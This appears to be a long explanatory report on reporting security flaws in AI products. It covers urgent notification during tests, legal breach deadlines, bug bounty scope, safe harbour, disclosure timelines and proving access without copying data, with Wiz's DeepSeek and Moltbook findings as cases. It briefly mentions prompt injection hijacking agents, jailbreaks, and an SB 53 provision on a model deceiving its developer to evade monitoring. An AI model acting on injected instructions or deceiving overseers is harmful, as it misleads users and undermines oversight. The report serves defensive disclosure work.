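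GSA has the parties set reporting thresholds before the test and says the system's owner and two security officers must be told about a high-risk flaw. The PCI Security Standards Council lets the parties decide about updates and says the owner may want to start its incident response plan when an exploit succeeds.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) is binding law that governs the covert tests EU authorities require of large banks, insurers, stock exchanges and some other financial firms. During the active attack, which lasts at least twelve weeks, the testers must report at least weekly to the authority's test managers and to the firm's control team, the few people who know about the test. The testers then have four weeks to deliver their report. The regulation's articles contain no separate rule for urgent findings. The ECB's guidance partly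 fills this gap by recommending daily meetings and providing for direct, urgent contact with the control team.

| Body | Urgent findings | Regular updates |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | As soon as testers discover them | The parties decide. For a one-month test, NIST suggests weekly meetings and daily reports during the attack. |
| GSA | To three named people, with no time limit | The owner can view findings during the test |
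| PCI Security Standards Council | The parties decide | The parties decide |
| European Commission | No separate rule | At least weekly |
| ECB | Direct contact when needed | At least weekly, ideally daily |

These differences matter most in long tests. On the EU's minimum schedule, a flaw found on the first day could wait sixteen weeks for the report. At the same daily risk of 1 per cent, the risk over that period is about 67 per cent. A weekly update cuts the wait to seven days and the risk to 7 per cent, and a call that leads to a stopgap within a day cuts the risk to 1 per cent. At a tenth of the daily rate, the three risks are about 11, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent.

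The formal repair plan takes longer still. After the attack ends, the firm's defenders have up to ten weeks to write their own report. The firm must then submit its repair plan within eight weeks of the authority confirming that both reports are complete. If the defenders and the firm use all the time allowed, a twelve-week test produces a repair plan thirty weeks after it began, not counting the time the authority takes. The control team can arrange an urgent repair sooner, but the rules of engagement should state that it will.

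### Signs of an earlier intruder

Suppose instead that at 19:00 on day three, the company searches its logs and finds that a customer account requested 400 conversations in numerical order three weeks earlier. The test had not started then, so somebody else has used the flaw.

The tester's records are now evidence. Under PTES, testers save all their logs of actions and times, hash them and give them to the client. Hashing computes a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered, so the client can later show that nobody has edited the logs. Investigators can use the logs to separate the tester's requests from the intruder's. The logs also protect the tester, whom the company might otherwise suspect of the earlier copying.

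The guides disagree about how much of the test should stop. GSA requires all testing to stop at once, and the system's owner and both security officers must approve before it resumes. NIST recommends suspending testing until the owner has dealt with the incident, but says that in many cases only testing on the affected systems needs to pause. PTES leaves the response to the client. GSA's rule is safer in the first hours, when nobody knows how far the intruder got and more testing would fill the logs with suspicious activity. Once the company knows which systems the intruder reached, NIST's narrower pause wastes less of a ten-day contract.

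The tester should also leave any signs of an intruder in place. Deleting a strange account or a planted instruction in the system prompt may destroy the best evidence of who put it there. The tester can report these signs to the contact by telephone, since the intruder may be reading the company's email.

In a covert test, the owner's staff may also mistake the tester for a criminal. The ECB tells the person running the test to step in and pause it if, for example, defenders start shutting down critical servers or somebody files a police report. To help the control team tell the test from a real attack, the testers should give it a list of the internet domains, email addresses and files they will use, as far as they know them in advance. If the control team asks about an attack that is not on the list, the testers should check their logs before answering, because wrongly saying the attack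 was theirs would lead the bank to ignore a real intruder.

### Illegal material

PTES reverses the usual order of notification when testers find illegal data, such as child sexual abuse material, which is its own example. Testers notify the police immediately and the customer afterwards. PTES adds, "Do not take direction from the customer."

Testers usually call the owner first because the owner can fix the problem. Here, the owner or one of its employees may be a suspect, and a warning could give that person time to destroy the evidence. The tester must also avoid taking a screenshot, the normal proof of any other finding, because possessing a copy is itself a crime in many countries. It is safer to stop, write down the location and time, and wait for instructions from the police.

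The exception is narrow. A company that keeps customer conversations longer than privacy law allows may be breaking the law, but the tester reports that finding to the client in the usual way. The nondisclosure agreement should state that the tester may report serious crimes to the police, so that everyone involved knows the terms before such a discovery.

Some tests of AI systems are more likely than other security tests to uncover illegal material. A tester with access to training data may find illegal images among the millions collected from the web, and users may have uploaded others. Image generators are harder to deal with because testing their safeguards could create illegal images. The owner's permission may not be a defence, so the parties need legal advice before anyone attempts such a test.

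### The owner's legal deadlines

The call to the owner can also trigger a legal deadline. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights or freedoms at risk.

Under the GDPR, a flaw amounts to a breach only if personal data has been lost, destroyed or altered, or if somebody has disclosed or accessed it without authorisation. When a contracted tester sees part of one conversation, the company has usually authorised that access, so this alone would not normally be a breach. There could be a breach if the tester went beyond the agreed scope or lost a laptop containing copied conversations.

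The company's duty to notify therefore depends on what the log search finds. If there was no earlier use of the flaw, the company only has to repair it. If a stranger collected 400 conversations, that is a breach, and the company could hardly argue that the people who wrote them face no risk.

The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers a company aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The Board allows a short investigation first but expects it to start promptly, so a company cannot extend the deadline by leaving its logs unread. In the chatbot case, the company has that certainty at 19:00 on day three, so the deadline is 19:00 on day six. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. If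 the risk to the affected customers is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell them too, without undue delay.

In November 2025, Brussels proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches likely to pose a high risk.

Developers of the most capable models have additional deadlines. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its incident deadlines apply to signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The chatbot company only rents its model, so neither set of rules applies to it.

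| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |
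| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

Under the code, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under SB 53, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 15-day report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority such as the police.

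The code requires developers to report stolen weights within five days, even if nobody has yet misused the copy. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this part of the law would not require a developer to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The code's approach makes more sense for weights, because any injury may come months after the theft.

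SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so provoking deception in such a test does not by itself create an incident for the developer to report.

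## Reporting without a contract, and flaws shared by several companies

An outsider who finds the same chatbot leak doesn't have the emergency contact list that the company gave its hired tester. They have to rely on whatever the company has published, which at best is a disclosure policy with a form or an email address. Some companies also publish the address in a security.txt file, which has a standard format and location so that researchers can find it.

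The outsider may also wait much longer for an answer. The hired tester reached the deputy 35 minutes after seeing the stranger's conversation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge outside reports within three business days, so somebody who writes on a Friday evening may hear nothing until Wednesday. That is a long time not to know whether anyone has read the message when private conversations are leaking. Many companies set no deadline for acknowledging reports.

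### Which address takes which flaw

AI companies usually separate flaws in their computer systems from bad behaviour by their models. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 cover its infrastructure and code, and researchers report those flaws through HackerOne, a firm that hosts bounty programmes for many companies. The programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers email safety issues and jailbreaks to the "modelbugbounty" mailbox. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different mailbox for jailbreaks, "usersafety". Staff may forward messages between the two, but a person with an urgent finding can't tell whether they do.

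OpenAI has two public bounties. Its Security Bug Bounty covers flaws that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions. The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, covers risks that may not count as security flaws, such as ways to evade an account ban. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes on particular harms, including biological risks. OpenAI wants people to report security incidents through a third route, immediately and in encrypted form.

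The table shows where some typical findings would go.

| Finding | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The server shows a customer somebody else's conversation | HackerOne | Security Bug Bounty |
| Text on a web page hijacks a user's agent and leaks the user's data | No explicit rule | Safety Bug Bounty, if the attack works at least half the time |
| A user jailbreaks the model | The modelbugbounty mailbox | Private programmes only |
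| The model prints what may be another customer's record | HackerOne if the record is real, out of scope if the model invented it | Security Bug Bounty if the record is real |

Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages people to report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists theft of sensitive data and "rogue actions" among the flaws that qualify. Prompt injection is a common way of causing both, so a report's eligibility may depend on whether the researcher describes the method or the result. In early 2025, before this programme existed, Google advised anyone unsure where to report a flaw to use its main reward programme, which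 is still a sensible default for an urgent finding.

### Urgent reports in the wrong queue

Sorting reports by kind of flaw works badly when nobody can yet tell what kind a flaw is. Suppose a researcher types an odd prompt and a chatbot prints a stranger's medical history. The researcher may call this a jailbreak, because a prompt caused it, and send it to the mailbox for model behaviour. The people who read that mailbox may be collecting examples for the next round of training, not watching for live leaks. If the researcher sends it to the security team instead, the team may close it as a hallucination. OpenAI paid for Uzonyi's leak report only after reopening it.

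OpenAI says its two bounty teams may send reports to each other. That is better than closing a misdirected report, but OpenAI's announcement sets no time limit for the transfer.

Researchers can improve their chances by putting the effect first. "One customer can read another customer's records" is a better subject line than "jailbreak in your chatbot". Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, counted how companies' disclosure policies treat different AI flaws. Improper access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, and improper authorisation in all eight. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaking in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7. The name a researcher gives an incident can therefore affect whether it is in scope.

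OpenAI's safety bounty also requires that an agent hijacking attack work at least 50 per cent of the time. This threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts the researcher should make, and a short trial is unreliable. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent has about a 38 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than five times and missing the threshold. An attack with a true rate of 40 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times and meeting it.

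The threshold is also a poor guide to urgency. If an attacker plants text on a web page that 1,000 agents read, and the attack works on one in ten, it hijacks about 100 of them. A researcher who finds such an attack should report it at once and state the success rate, even if it earns no reward.

Companies also have to pick out urgent reports from a growing number of worthless ones. Keverenge (2026) describes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* how Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product flaws through its open-source reward programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept and may close false or theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI. These filters are reasonable, but a researcher's hasty warning without evidence now looks much like an automated submission. Two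 accounts and a short list of steps to reproduce the leak are usually enough to set a report apart.

### Companies without a channel

Piao and colleagues also measured how often a researcher would find no contact for reporting a flaw. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for a disclosure policy in security.txt files, on the big bounty platforms, through web searches and on the companies' own sites. They found policies or contacts for 168 companies and nothing for the other 96 (36 per cent). Of all 264 companies, 40 per cent ran a bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave little more than an email address.

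Only 18 per cent of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies. To classify what these policies contained, the team split the relevant text into 422 passages. Two researchers independently coded 100 of them and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one then coded the rest. The companies fell into three groups:

- **Proactive** (46 companies) state how they treat AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively invite reports and give details, 29 simply add AI to their existing lists, and eight send AI problems to a separate channel without a reward.
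- **Silent** (115) accept reports but have not adapted their policies to AI.
- **Restrictive** (103) either have no channel, which is true of 96, or refuse reports about AI.

Only 8 per cent of the companies that provide models had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of those selling data science and machine learning platforms. A researcher who finds a flaw in a well-known model will therefore usually have somewhere to report it, but may not if the same flaw appears in a smaller product built on that model.

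The study's limits could bias its results in either direction. A silent company may still repair AI flaws, as the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. The team could not see private bounty programmes and may have missed some addresses, though a researcher with an urgent finding might miss them too. But Gartner's lists favour established products, so small companies probably do worse, and a published address does not guarantee that anyone reads the reports sent to it. The data end in August 2025. OpenAI, which the team counted among the eight companies with a separate unpaid channel, has since opened its safety bounty. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, but the team found only 48 policies that mention AI, a discrepancy too small to change the overall picture.

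A researcher who finds no contact address, or gets no answer, can turn to an outside coordinator. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at SEI, accepts reports about any company's systems and can contact the company for the researcher. Many countries have a similar body, such as Spain's INCIBE, which published the advisory on the Millie chatbot.

### One form for many recipients

After a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI, Longpre and co-authors proposed a more general remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard reports and the shared system.

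To design *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients of reports said they need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked. A researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each, and there was little sign that AI developers pass such reports to their competitors.

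FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one website, which works like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the site blocks the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
2. The other two answers place the report in one of four categories (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard), and the site shows only the questions that apply.
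3. The reporter identifies the system and describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available, including steps to reproduce the flaw, plans for publication and a session identifier that helps the developer find the right logs.
4. The site produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the answers.
5. The reporter downloads the file, or chooses among dozens of developers, agencies and databases and has the site send it to them.

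By default, the site keeps no copy of a report, so an intruder would not find a central store of unfixed flaws. The reporter still decides who receives the report.

If the reporter sends the file to CERT/CC, it enters the system the centre already uses for ordinary software. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review the report and, if warranted, coordinate disclosure with the other affected developers and suppliers. They can also give the flaw a public identification number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. For shared flaws, the coordination is the most useful part of the scheme, because a single researcher rarely knows which other products have the same weakness.

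FLARE-AI's effect on repair times is still unknown. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers used their comments to improve the form, but nobody has yet compared it with existing systems in actual use. A form also can't ensure that anyone reads a report sent at night, so for an urgent flaw the reporter should still telephone if there is a number to call.

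Sending a report widely also makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, sending it to 30 recipients would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one leak. Some of the databases exist to publish what they receive. Anthropic's rules also forbid researchers from telling third parties about a flaw without its written agreement, so a researcher who selects every recipient could break the policy that protects them. An urgent report with a working attack should at first go only to the affected developers and, where needed, a coordinator. It can go to the public databases after the flaw is repaired.

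### What safe harbour protects

A researcher who tests a company's system without a contract may break the company's terms of use, and perhaps the law, so a safe harbour (a promise not to sue) matters more to them than to a hired tester. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 18 per cent of the others.

Anthropic gives this promise to people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, and decides by itself whether they have done so. It will generally presume good faith in anyone who keeps to the rules. Researchers put their protection at risk if they:

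- demand payment as a condition of reporting the flaw
- threaten to publish irresponsibly
- attack other people's accounts or deceive staff
- keep data they came across
- tell others about the flaw before Anthropic agrees in writing

The company is thus the judge in its own case. In practice, its reputation is probably a better safeguard than the wording, because a company that sued a careful researcher would soon receive fewer reports. Still, researchers should phrase deadlines carefully. Anthropic's 2025 policy asks them to state any plans to publish, so "I intend to publish on 1 March and am happy to discuss the date" is fine. "Pay me or I publish on 1 March" is extortion. "Fix this by 1 March or I publish" falls between the two, and a cautious researcher would avoid it. Saving a copy of the policy also helps, because Anthropic applies the version in force at the time of the report.

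A safe harbour promise binds only the company that makes it. A cloud provider whose servers the researcher accessed can still sue, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The research must aim solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, the researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money does not qualify. The policy helps researchers even where a company has published no safe harbour, but it gives defendants no right enforceable in court and does not bind state prosecutors, other countries or companies that sue.

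*United States v. Sullivan* concerned a company that used its bug bounty to hide a data theft. In November 2016, two men told Uber that they had downloaded data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, and demanded a six-figure payment. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had the company pay them $100,000 through its bounty programme. The men signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan hid the breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an earlier one at Uber. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025 and rejected the argument that the agreements had made the men's access lawful after the fact.

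An honest researcher has little to fear from this ruling, since the two men copied the data and demanded money, and either act would have disqualified them from a safe harbour like Anthropic's. The ruling matters mainly to companies, which have to give permission before the access and must still tell regulators about a breach after paying a bounty. If an outsider's report shows that customer data has already been taken, the security team should involve the company's lawyers before offering a reward in return for silence.

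Even if a safe harbour reliably protects researchers from lawsuits, a company can still stop their work by banning accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts, and neither of Anthropic's policies contains a promise not to do so. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI companies protect good-faith researchers from suspension as well as from lawsuits. Because a real attacker could also claim to be a researcher, they suggested letting independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, and giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. This would suit a planned study better than an urgent discovery, because someone who stumbles on a leak has no time to apply for approval.

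### When the flaw is in somebody else's software

Suppose the company traces its chatbot leak to an open-source library that stores conversations, and that 100 other companies use the same library. Fixing its own copy protects its own customers, but the other companies' customers remain exposed until somebody tells the library's maintainers.

Delay is more dangerous when several companies share a flaw, because attackers can discover it at any of them. If they find it at a rate of 0.001 per day at each of 100 companies, the combined rate is 0.1 per day, and the chance that somebody finds it within a week is about 50 per cent. The true chance would be lower, since the same few attackers probably target many of the companies, but it could still be far higher than the risk at a single company.

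The hired tester knows about the library but may not be allowed to warn its maintainers, because a nondisclosure agreement normally covers everything the test reveals. The owner is free to tell them. Once its own chatbot is safe, however, the owner has less reason to hurry, and it may not want anyone to learn that it had a leak. The parties can deal with this before the test by adding a term such as:

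> If a finding comes from software that other organisations also use, the owner will report it to the supplier within two working days. If the owner has not done so by then, the tester may report it without naming the owner.

The tester can avoid naming the owner by reproducing the flaw on a fresh copy of the library and sending only that demonstration. Two days is a reasonable limit for a leak like this one. If attackers are already using the flaw, the owner should call the supplier the same day.

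Anthropic's bounty rules create a similar problem for outside researchers. The rules forbid telling any third party about the flaw before Anthropic agrees, but let researchers report similar flaws in other organisations' services. A library is not obviously a service, so it is unclear whether its maintainers count as a forbidden third party. The researcher can ask Anthropic for permission, or test the library separately and leave Anthropic out of the report. Anthropic may share details of the flaw with third parties as needed to fix it. If a third party then fixes the flaw, the researcher may get $100, which is little incentive to look for such flaws.

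The supplier can also be the model's developer. When an attack on a customer chatbot exploits a weakness in the rented model, the chatbot's owner can block that attack but cannot retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on other people's models either forward such reports to the developer, or disclose which models they use and direct researchers to the developer's policy.

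When an attack works on several developers' models, Anthropic's 2025 policy is that researchers should send a separate report to each affected company. It is best to send the reports at the same time, because if one developer publicly describes its fix first, readers can try the attack on the other developers' models. Each report should also name the other recipients, if the companies' rules allow it, so that the developers can agree on a publication date.

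### The Glasswing agreements

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Quartz (2026), the programme, called Project Glasswing, included about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and participants had to keep their findings within it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that the partners reported their findings to Anthropic, not to other defenders.

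Anthropic said that its partners had asked for confidentiality before sharing sensitive findings, and feared that attackers would single them out (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). But software is rarely unique to one company. If a bank found a flaw in a product that a small hospital also used, the confidentiality agreement could prevent the bank from warning the hospital.

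In May 2026, Anthropic told partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they followed the norms of responsible disclosure. The change became public on 18 May. That day, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Anthropic had begun notifying partners the week before, so his letter cannot have prompted the change, though Quartz mentions wider pressure from lawmakers.

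The new terms removed a barrier to disclosure but don't require it, so a partner may still repair its own systems and tell nobody. Critics may be wrong that wider access would have been safer, but the partners were the first to see flaws that affected everyone.

According to The Next Web, critics complain that access is unequal, because the organisations in Glasswing learn what Mythos can find before everyone else, and those outside depend on the partners' willingness to share. In October 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reported that Anthropic had since merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access.

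### The deadlines AI companies set for others

AI companies are themselves the outsiders when they find flaws in other people's software, which they often do with their own models. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines after which Anthropic aims to publish details even if the supplier has not fixed the flaw. The deadlines are much shorter for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

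| Step | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a repair | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old time limits assumed two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic now sees this happen more often, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If outsiders find and exploit a flaw at a rate of 0.01 per day, the chance of exploitation is 59 per cent within 90 days and 26 per cent within 30.

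The shorter deadline reduces the risk only if it makes suppliers repair flaws faster. If a volunteer maintainer needs 60 days, publication on day 30 gives attackers the details a month before the repair. Anthropic therefore sends a suggested repair where it can, may grant 14 more days to a supplier that is making progress, and will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. It has not always kept to its own limits. By November 2026, some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and Anthropic gave the maintainers another 30 days.

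When a pattern affects many projects, Anthropic aims to notify all affected parties and give them what they need to respond before it publishes. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadlines and normally keeps a flaw private until the supplier agrees to publication. But OpenAI reserves the right to tell CISA, national response teams or the public without the supplier's consent, for example if the supplier does not respond or attackers are already using the flaw. Telling a coordinator is often the better choice when the flaw is in a shared library, because the coordinator can warn the library's other users without publishing the attack.

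Both companies can thus proceed when a supplier doesn't respond. Anthropic's rules for people who report flaws in its own systems don't give researchers the same option. They must wait for written confirmation, however long it takes. The difference is partly justified, because Anthropic can repair its own service centrally, while its customers could do little with an early warning except stop using it. But central repair is also usually faster, which supports a short deadline. A company that gives a volunteer maintainer 30 days could reasonably accept the same limit for itself, and let researchers go to a coordinator after 15 days without a reply.

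## Proving access without taking user data, training data or weights

Whoever reports a flaw has to convince the owner that it is real, usually with a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that an attack works. In the chatbot test, one stranger's conversation is enough. If the server holds 50,000, downloading them all would prove almost nothing more, because the same flaw affects every conversation number.

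### Why trusted testers should not keep copies

Downloading data can expose it even when the owner chose the tester and has a signed nondisclosure agreement, because the tester's laptop can still be compromised. The data also rarely stays in one place. The laptop makes a backup, a colleague gets a copy to check the report, and a file transfer service keeps what passes through it. If each of these four copies has a 1 per cent chance of leaking within a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 4 per cent. That risk falls on every customer whose conversations are in the evidence file, so saving one conversation instead of 50,000 limits it to one customer.

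Testing firms are also attractive targets, since their machines may hold data from many clients together with instructions for breaking into each one.

The customers who typed their medical or legal questions into the chatbot did not agree to the test or choose the tester, and they usually don't know that a test is taking place.

Bulk copying can also complicate the investigation that follows. A tester who downloads conversations as evidence requests them in numerical order, just as an intruder stealing them does. The two patterns look identical in the logs, so the owner's staff have to work out which requests came from the tester before they know whether a theft took place.

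### How the data clauses differ

PTES says testers should not view or download certain information, such as health records protected by US law, even when reaching sensitive information is a goal of the test. They can instead take a screenshot of the file permissions and the database schema (the list of tables and columns), or display a list of files without opening them, as long as the filenames contain no personal details. PTES compares this to showing that a vault door was open without taking the money. The tester and the client should discuss how cautious to be, but PTES says testing firms should protect themselves legally whatever the client thinks.

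The PCI Security Standards Council advises testers who reach card data to notify the organisation immediately, record exactly what data they accessed and how, and keep whatever they acquired to a minimum. They should not dump a full database onto their own machine. One of the council's suggested criteria for a successful test is direct observation of restricted data, so a tester can succeed without copying anything.

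Anthropic lets bounty researchers exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. Researchers must not download or retain any data, and must report accidental access. Anthropic's general disclosure policy has the same clauses.

OpenAI was more specific in the bounty rules it published when its top reward was $20,000. Under those rules, a researcher whose finding exposes other people's data, or OpenAI's own confidential data, must stop testing, report immediately and delete all copies. OpenAI refers researchers to its bounty page for the detailed rules, which it can change at any time, so they should read the current version before they start.

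Anthropic's rules don't explicitly require researchers to stop, although continuing would soon exceed the minimum. OpenAI's version is better for an urgent finding because the same instruction covers reporting and ending the test. Neither company says how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's demand for a working proof of concept could tempt a nervous researcher to collect more than necessary.

A hired tester may have a good reason not to delete data immediately. In the chatbot test, the tester kept the recorded response encrypted until the owner decided what to do with it. That is sensible when a contract sets rules for storage. A bounty researcher has no such contract and should follow the company's published rule.

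### Proving access to user data

The tester on day three reached a stranger's conversation first and confirmed the flaw with two accounts afterwards. The reverse order would have involved no customer at all:

1. Create two accounts, A and B. If the product groups users by company, put them in separate companies.
2. As B, start a conversation and type in a random phrase.
3. As A, ask the server for B's conversation by its number.
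4. If the phrase comes back, the flaw is real.

Anthropic requires bounty researchers to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and to put their HackerOne name in every request. This lets its staff find a researcher's traffic in the logs and more easily check what the researcher did.

Testers can't always demonstrate a flaw with two test accounts. An internal assistant may have no public sign-up page, or the flaw may affect only old records that new accounts don't have. In these cases, the system's owner can plant a record before the test, such as an invented customer whose notes contain a random code. The planted record must be stored in the same place as the real ones and have the same permissions, because reading a record in a separate test folder would not show that customer records are exposed.

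A planted code also helps testers rule out hallucination. Twelve random letters and digits can form about 4.7 billion billion codes, so a chatbot that prints the right one has read it somewhere.

A tester with direct access to a database can request a count of the rows instead of the rows. A count of 50,000, where an ordinary user should get zero, shows that the rows are readable. The schema alone is weaker evidence, because a user may be able to see the names of tables without being able to read their contents. To show that a particular column, such as the one holding passwords, is readable, the tester can count the rows in which it is not empty. The database has to read the column to produce the count, but it returns only a number.

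The chatbot tester has no such access and cannot count conversations without opening them. But if the server numbers conversations in order, the tester can start a new one and check its number. If the number is 50,112, customers have started at most about 50,000 conversations.

### What Wiz did at DeepSeek and Moltbook

Researchers from Wiz, a cloud-security firm, have twice found AI companies' databases open to the internet. Their accounts show how these methods work in practice and where testers are tempted to go further.

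In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Wiz reports finding about 30 internet-facing addresses and, on two of them, a database that anyone could query without a password. The researchers ran a command that lists the tables. One table contained over a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with chat history and secret keys in plain text. Depending on its configuration, the database might also have let an intruder read files from the server. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond "enumeration" (listing what is there). DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure on 31 January.

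Wiz showed restraint, but its researchers must have seen at least some of the tables' contents, because a list of tables doesn't show that a column contains people's chats. Wiz does not say how much data they saw or whether they deleted it.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives more detail. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, whose founder said AI wrote all its code. On 31 January 2026, Wiz found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such keys can safely be public if the database restricts which rows each visitor may read, but Moltbook's did not. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could reach thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the keys of about 1.5 million agents.

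Wiz's published queries requested very little of the data in the roughly 4.75 million exposed records. One requested the names and keys of three agents, and another requested the email addresses and names of five owners. But each of the three keys would have let its holder take over an agent's account, and counting the non-empty keys would have shown the same exposure without fetching any.

The researchers also examined the table of private messages and found working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. Whether this was justified is harder to judge. The discovery was useful because the owners of those keys needed to replace them, and a row count would not have revealed the problem. But a query that counted messages containing the prefix of an OpenAI key would probably have found it without anyone reading the messages.

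The write test is the weakest part of the work. Wiz showed that strangers could edit posts by replacing the title and text of an existing post on the live site with a notice about responsible disclosure. Moltbook then blocked write access, so the researcher could not restore the post, and Moltbook's team deleted the content a few hours later. The notice was harmless, but other people's AI agents read these posts and could have acted on a less careful edit. Wiz could have run the test more safely by publishing a post from its own account and editing it without logging in.

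Wiz says it deleted all the data it accessed during the research and while checking the fixes. It calls the review "non-intrusive", though the work included reading private messages and editing a live post.

The timeline also shows how a strict duty to stop could delay repairs. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook made its first repair at 23:29. The researchers kept checking and found the write access at 00:31 and more open tables at 00:50, one of them with over 29,000 email addresses. Moltbook finished the repairs at 01:00. If Wiz had stopped testing after its first report, those tables might have stayed open much longer. A researcher can get the same benefit within OpenAI's rule by stopping, reporting and asking permission to check the repair. Wiz was already working with Moltbook's maintainer when it made the later checks.

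### Training data in storage and in the model

A tester can reach training data by breaking into the company's storage or by getting the model to repeat text it has memorised. The methods for user data also work well for stored datasets. The tester can list the files with their sizes and permissions, or read a document that the owner planted. Opening files at random is a bad idea, since a dataset gathered from the web can contain almost anything.

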